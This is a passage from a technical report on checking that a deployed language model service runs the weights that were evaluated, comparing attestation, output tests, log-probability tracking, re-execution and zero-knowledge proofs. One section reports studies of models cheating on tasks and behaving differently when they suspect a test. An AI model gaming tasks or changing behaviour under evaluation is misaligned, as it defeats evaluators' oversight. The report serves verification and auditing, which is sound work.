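Differences in settings are probably a bigger concern. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different providers, possibly because of differences in chat templates, quantisation and serving software. The model hash and the configuration hash can cover chat templates and quantisation, and the software measurement covers the serving software.

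Because of the rounding, an auditor who reruns a signed prompt on the evaluated weights can't treat a different answer as proof of cheating. Statistical tests of a model's outputs have to allow for the same variation. Engines can remove this variation, but they run somewhat slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' method slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and works only within one type of GPU. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, gives identical results across GPU types. If the lab used such a system, an auditor with the weights could rerun any signed prompt and expect exactly the same text.

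### When the test differs from normal use

According to the example record, the evaluator tested the model without tools. If the lab then connects the same weights to a web browser and a program that runs code, h stays the same, but the 3.0% failure rate no longer describes the product. Ansari argues that when a model can use tools in a loop and keep notes between steps, its capability comes from that surrounding system as much as from the weights.

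What a model can do also depends on how much computation it may use for each answer. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the deployer uses repeated attempts or longer reasoning. These numbers are illustrative, but because of this effect, a test with short answers can miss what the deployed model can do. The evaluator should test with the most computation per answer that the service permits, and the measured configuration should enforce that limit.

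A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of test runs. That figure alone doesn't show whether doing so changed the model's behavior.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53% of runs. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

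Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score. Telling it what the test measured raised the score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score.

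These findings may be consistent, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. In that case, a test can make a model look safer when its purpose is obvious and less safe when the model misreads that purpose. Developers don't always publish enough to show which has happened. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

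A hash can't correct for this, because the weights are the same in both situations. But attested servers would let an evaluator make its test more like normal use. The evaluator could open ordinary accounts, check each server as any client does, and send its questions through the public service. It would then know that the answers came from weights with hash h in the configuration that users get. The lab couldn't read the questions if the measured software kept them inside the TEE. Their wording could still reveal the test to the model, so the evaluator would have to write questions that resemble what real users send.

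## Testing outputs and other ways to catch a substituted model

Most providers offer no attestation, so a customer who suspects a substitution usually has only the answers to go on. Cai and colleagues studied what such a customer can find out, treating the question as a statistical test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the service gives it. The null hypothesis, which the tester accepts unless the evidence contradicts it, is that the provider is honest:

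```
H0:  P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)   for every prompt x the tester might send
```

The tester rejects the null hypothesis that the service is running the evaluated model if its answers differ from a reference copy's by more than chance would explain. A dishonest provider can make detection less likely by quantising the model, which changes the answers only slightly, or by sending only some requests to the substitute. It can also recognise well-known test questions and use the evaluated model for those, or stop returning extra data that the tests rely on.

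### What the text alone can show

Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A customer could therefore probably notice another company's model, but not the lab's 8-bit copy. Benchmarks don't help much either. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on the MMLU knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

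Model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced, compares whole distributions of answers. It measures the distance between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

```
MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]
```

Here p and p′ are independent answers from the reference model P, and q and q′ are answers from the service Q. E means the average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If P and Q are the same, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

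Suppose one prompt has a one-word answer. The reference model writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service writes "yes" 70% of the time:

```
two reference answers match:   0.9² + 0.1²            = 0.82
two service answers match:     0.7² + 0.3²            = 0.58
one of each matches:           0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3  = 0.66
MMD²  =  0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66                       = 0.08
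```

The distance between real samples is never exactly zero, so the tester pools the two sets of answers, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the tester rejects H0.

Suppose the provider uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests. The service then writes "yes" 86% of the time, and MMD² falls by a factor of 25, to 0.0032. Because MMD² shrinks with the square of the substituted share, partial substitution is very effective at evading this test.

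The results of Cai and colleagues fit this pattern. On smaller models, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real substitution) stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. The test did better on larger models, but when only 20% of answers came from the copy, its power fell to about 0.05, the same as its false alarm rate. Differences in serving software can also produce large distances between the outputs of genuine copies of the same model.

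*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that looks for partial substitution while allowing for honest variation. The test runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable the text is under that model. An honest provider's settings, such as a higher temperature (more random word choice), tend to shift all the answers together. The test therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more improbable than expected by over three standard deviations.

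On two models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 31 billion, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the audit's power to detect the substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Model equality testing had no power in the settings where the two methods were compared. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees, or under a tenth of a cent per request, and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

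The improvement doesn't extend to the lab's 8-bit copy. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate serving choices, so they calibrate the test to accept both. The test also almost always missed one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when the answers were long.

A cheaper fingerprint relies on models' inability to choose at random. A model asked for a random number, for example, tends to favour certain numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers to such requests, which any text service can supply. The paper also cites tests by Gao's team of services offering Llama models, in which about a third deviated from the reference weights.

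### Log-probabilities

Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These provide much more information about the model than the chosen token does. Cai and colleagues think the strongest software method is to compare them with a reference copy's log-probabilities, but that this still isn't accurate enough by itself, because different GPUs and inference engines also change the numbers slightly. A provider can prevent the comparison by not returning log-probabilities.

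In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones, so they don't need a reference copy of the model. Their program sends the letter "x" every hour, asks for one token and averages each candidate token's log-probability over many requests. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

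The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving hardware, and it can't detect a substitution that began before the monitoring did. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A provider could also recognise the test prompt, the letter "x", and replay old log-probabilities.

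### When nobody outside has the weights

Closed models are harder to test because outsiders have no reference copy. Tracking a closed service's outputs over time can show that the service has changed, but not whether it ever ran the evaluated model.

An attested evaluation could supply the missing reference. After the 400 test prompts, the program inside the TEE could run a few thousand ordinary prompts, using the same system prompt and sampling settings that customers get. It would include a hash of the answers in the attestation report, and the evaluator would keep the answers themselves. Months later, the evaluator could send some of the same prompts from ordinary accounts and run a model equality test. The evaluator should not reuse those prompts afterward, because the lab could log them and treat them differently next time.

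This would still be weak at detecting quantisation. Also storing log-probabilities would strengthen the comparison, if the public service returns them. The lab might refuse to return them, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's design. Mei and colleagues' test needs the weights, so the evaluator could run it only in a TEE to which the lab sends the weights.

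### Re-running a sample of answers

If a verifier has the weights, it can repeat the calculation instead of comparing distributions. Ordinary sampling makes this difficult because the same model can choose different words each time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of the randomness by having the provider and verifier use the same random seed. Many inference engines choose the next token like this:

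```
chosen token = the token i with the largest  score_i + temperature × noise_i
```

The seed fixes the noise, so only rounding differences in the scores should change which token is chosen. The verifier reads the finished answer and recalculates every choice. If its own preferred token has a total of 5.31 and the provider's token has 5.30, rounding could easily explain the gap, but a gap of 2 would be suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

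In tests on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from unaltered ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the verifier and provider used different GPUs. Processing a finished answer is three to five times faster than generating it, so re-running one answer in a hundred would require roughly 0.2 to 0.3% more computing.

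Re-running can also catch faults that a model hash can't. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. The bug didn't affect the weights, so an attested server with the same bug would still have reported the right hash.

The provider can make checking faster by sending compact fingerprints of the model's activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation this way. *TOPLOC* describes an earlier scheme that uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and reports perfect detection of changed models, prompts and precision in its tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold fails on subtle changes such as quantisation. A provider could also evade fingerprint checks by writing the answer with a cheaper model and then passing the text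 through the right one to produce valid fingerprints.

For the lab's secret model, the re-running could happen on one attested machine in a data centre the lab doesn't control. The lab would send the weights there and could keep serving customers from ordinary GPUs. The machine would need each sampled answer's seed and full input, including the secret system prompt, which the lab could send encrypted.

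If the provider and verifier disagree, a referee can settle the dispute by recalculating a single step. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a procedure in which both sides commit to the state of their calculation after every step. The referee compares the middle states, discards the half that can't contain the first disagreement, and repeats until one step remains. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. Rounding can make honest parties disagree, so a system called TAO accepts results within a measured tolerance.

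A TEE can also check an ordinary GPU's work as it happens. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. To test whether C = AB, the TEE picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C will almost certainly fail. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with Intel TDX and models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The system doesn't need a confidential GPU, but it doesn't hide the weights from the GPU's owner either.

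### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't require a trusted chip or a verifier who has the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model and turns the calculation into equations. Anyone can then use the proof to check the equations at random points, where false ones almost certainly fail. Until recently this was far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, a system from 2024.

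Two systems from late 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a committed model produced a response. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system for models with public weights and compares it with FlashProve:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
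| Proving time per token | 23 milliseconds on one GPU | 9 milliseconds on one GPU, in batches |
| Time compared with ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |
| What the proof covers | Every token of the answer, including random sampling | One token by default; every token, by a looser test, as an option |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

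The figure of 70 to 95 times comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. If the cost grows in proportion to parameter count, a similar proof for the lab's model would cost about 14 cents. The lab couldn't use Sable for secret weights, though, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, by Solberg's estimate.

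FlashProve's speed looks less impressive under its default policy, because each proof takes about nine seconds of GPU time for a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the next token. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, so the provider has to serve that version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86% of positions. A proof would therefore not match the lab's existing evaluation record, so the evaluator would have to test the integer version and put its commitment in the record. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove answers from ordinary serving software instead, but one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

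One kind of proof takes less computation but is less secure. Allen and colleagues explain that the provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier checks one random path through the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to these values takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The check catches a provider that runs a different model and records its computation accurately, but it may miss one that fabricates the record. Each proof also reveals the weights along its path, so the method is unsuitable for a model whose weights must stay secret.

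### Which methods to combine

| Method | What the user has to trust | What it catches | Cost | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip makers, the machine's physical security and the measured software | Any change to the hashed files on a checked server | Under 1% to about a third of capacity, depending on the model and software | Yes |
| Output tests | The tester and its reference | Other models; rarely an 8-bit copy | Under $0.001 per request, plus GPU time | Only if the tester uses stored answers |
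| Log-probability tracking | The provider not to recognise the test | Small changes since monitoring began | $0.14 a year per service | Yes |
| Re-execution | The verifier and its hardware | 4-bit copies, wrong settings and serving bugs | A fifth to a third of the original computing for each checked answer | Only if the verifier runs in a TEE |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the proof software | Any departure from the committed calculation, for the tokens covered | 41 to 95 times ordinary inference | With FlashProve, but not with Sable |

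Attestation can detect an 8-bit copy of the model, but it covers only the servers that offer it, and a leaked signing key defeats it. An output test works on any server and doesn't depend on a chip's key, but it detects only larger differences between models. An evaluator with ordinary accounts might catch a lab that attested some servers and sent everyone else to a much smaller model. Neither method would reliably catch a lab that forged attestation reports for an 8-bit copy.

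Re-execution could help there, because the attested verifier would be in someone else's data centre, and a key taken from the lab's own server wouldn't let the lab alter the verifier's results. Karvonen and colleagues' strongest results are for 4-bit copies, so the evaluator should first measure how many tokens it needs to recognise an 8-bit copy.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chips, and the lab wouldn't have to prove every answer. An auditor could choose answers at random after users had received them and treat a missing proof as a failure. If the lab had used another model for 10% of answers, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If a proof took 50 times as much computation as the answer itself, proving one answer in a thousand would add 5% to the computing bill. The lab would still want to run the model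 in a TEE, because a proof doesn't stop the cloud operator from copying the weights.
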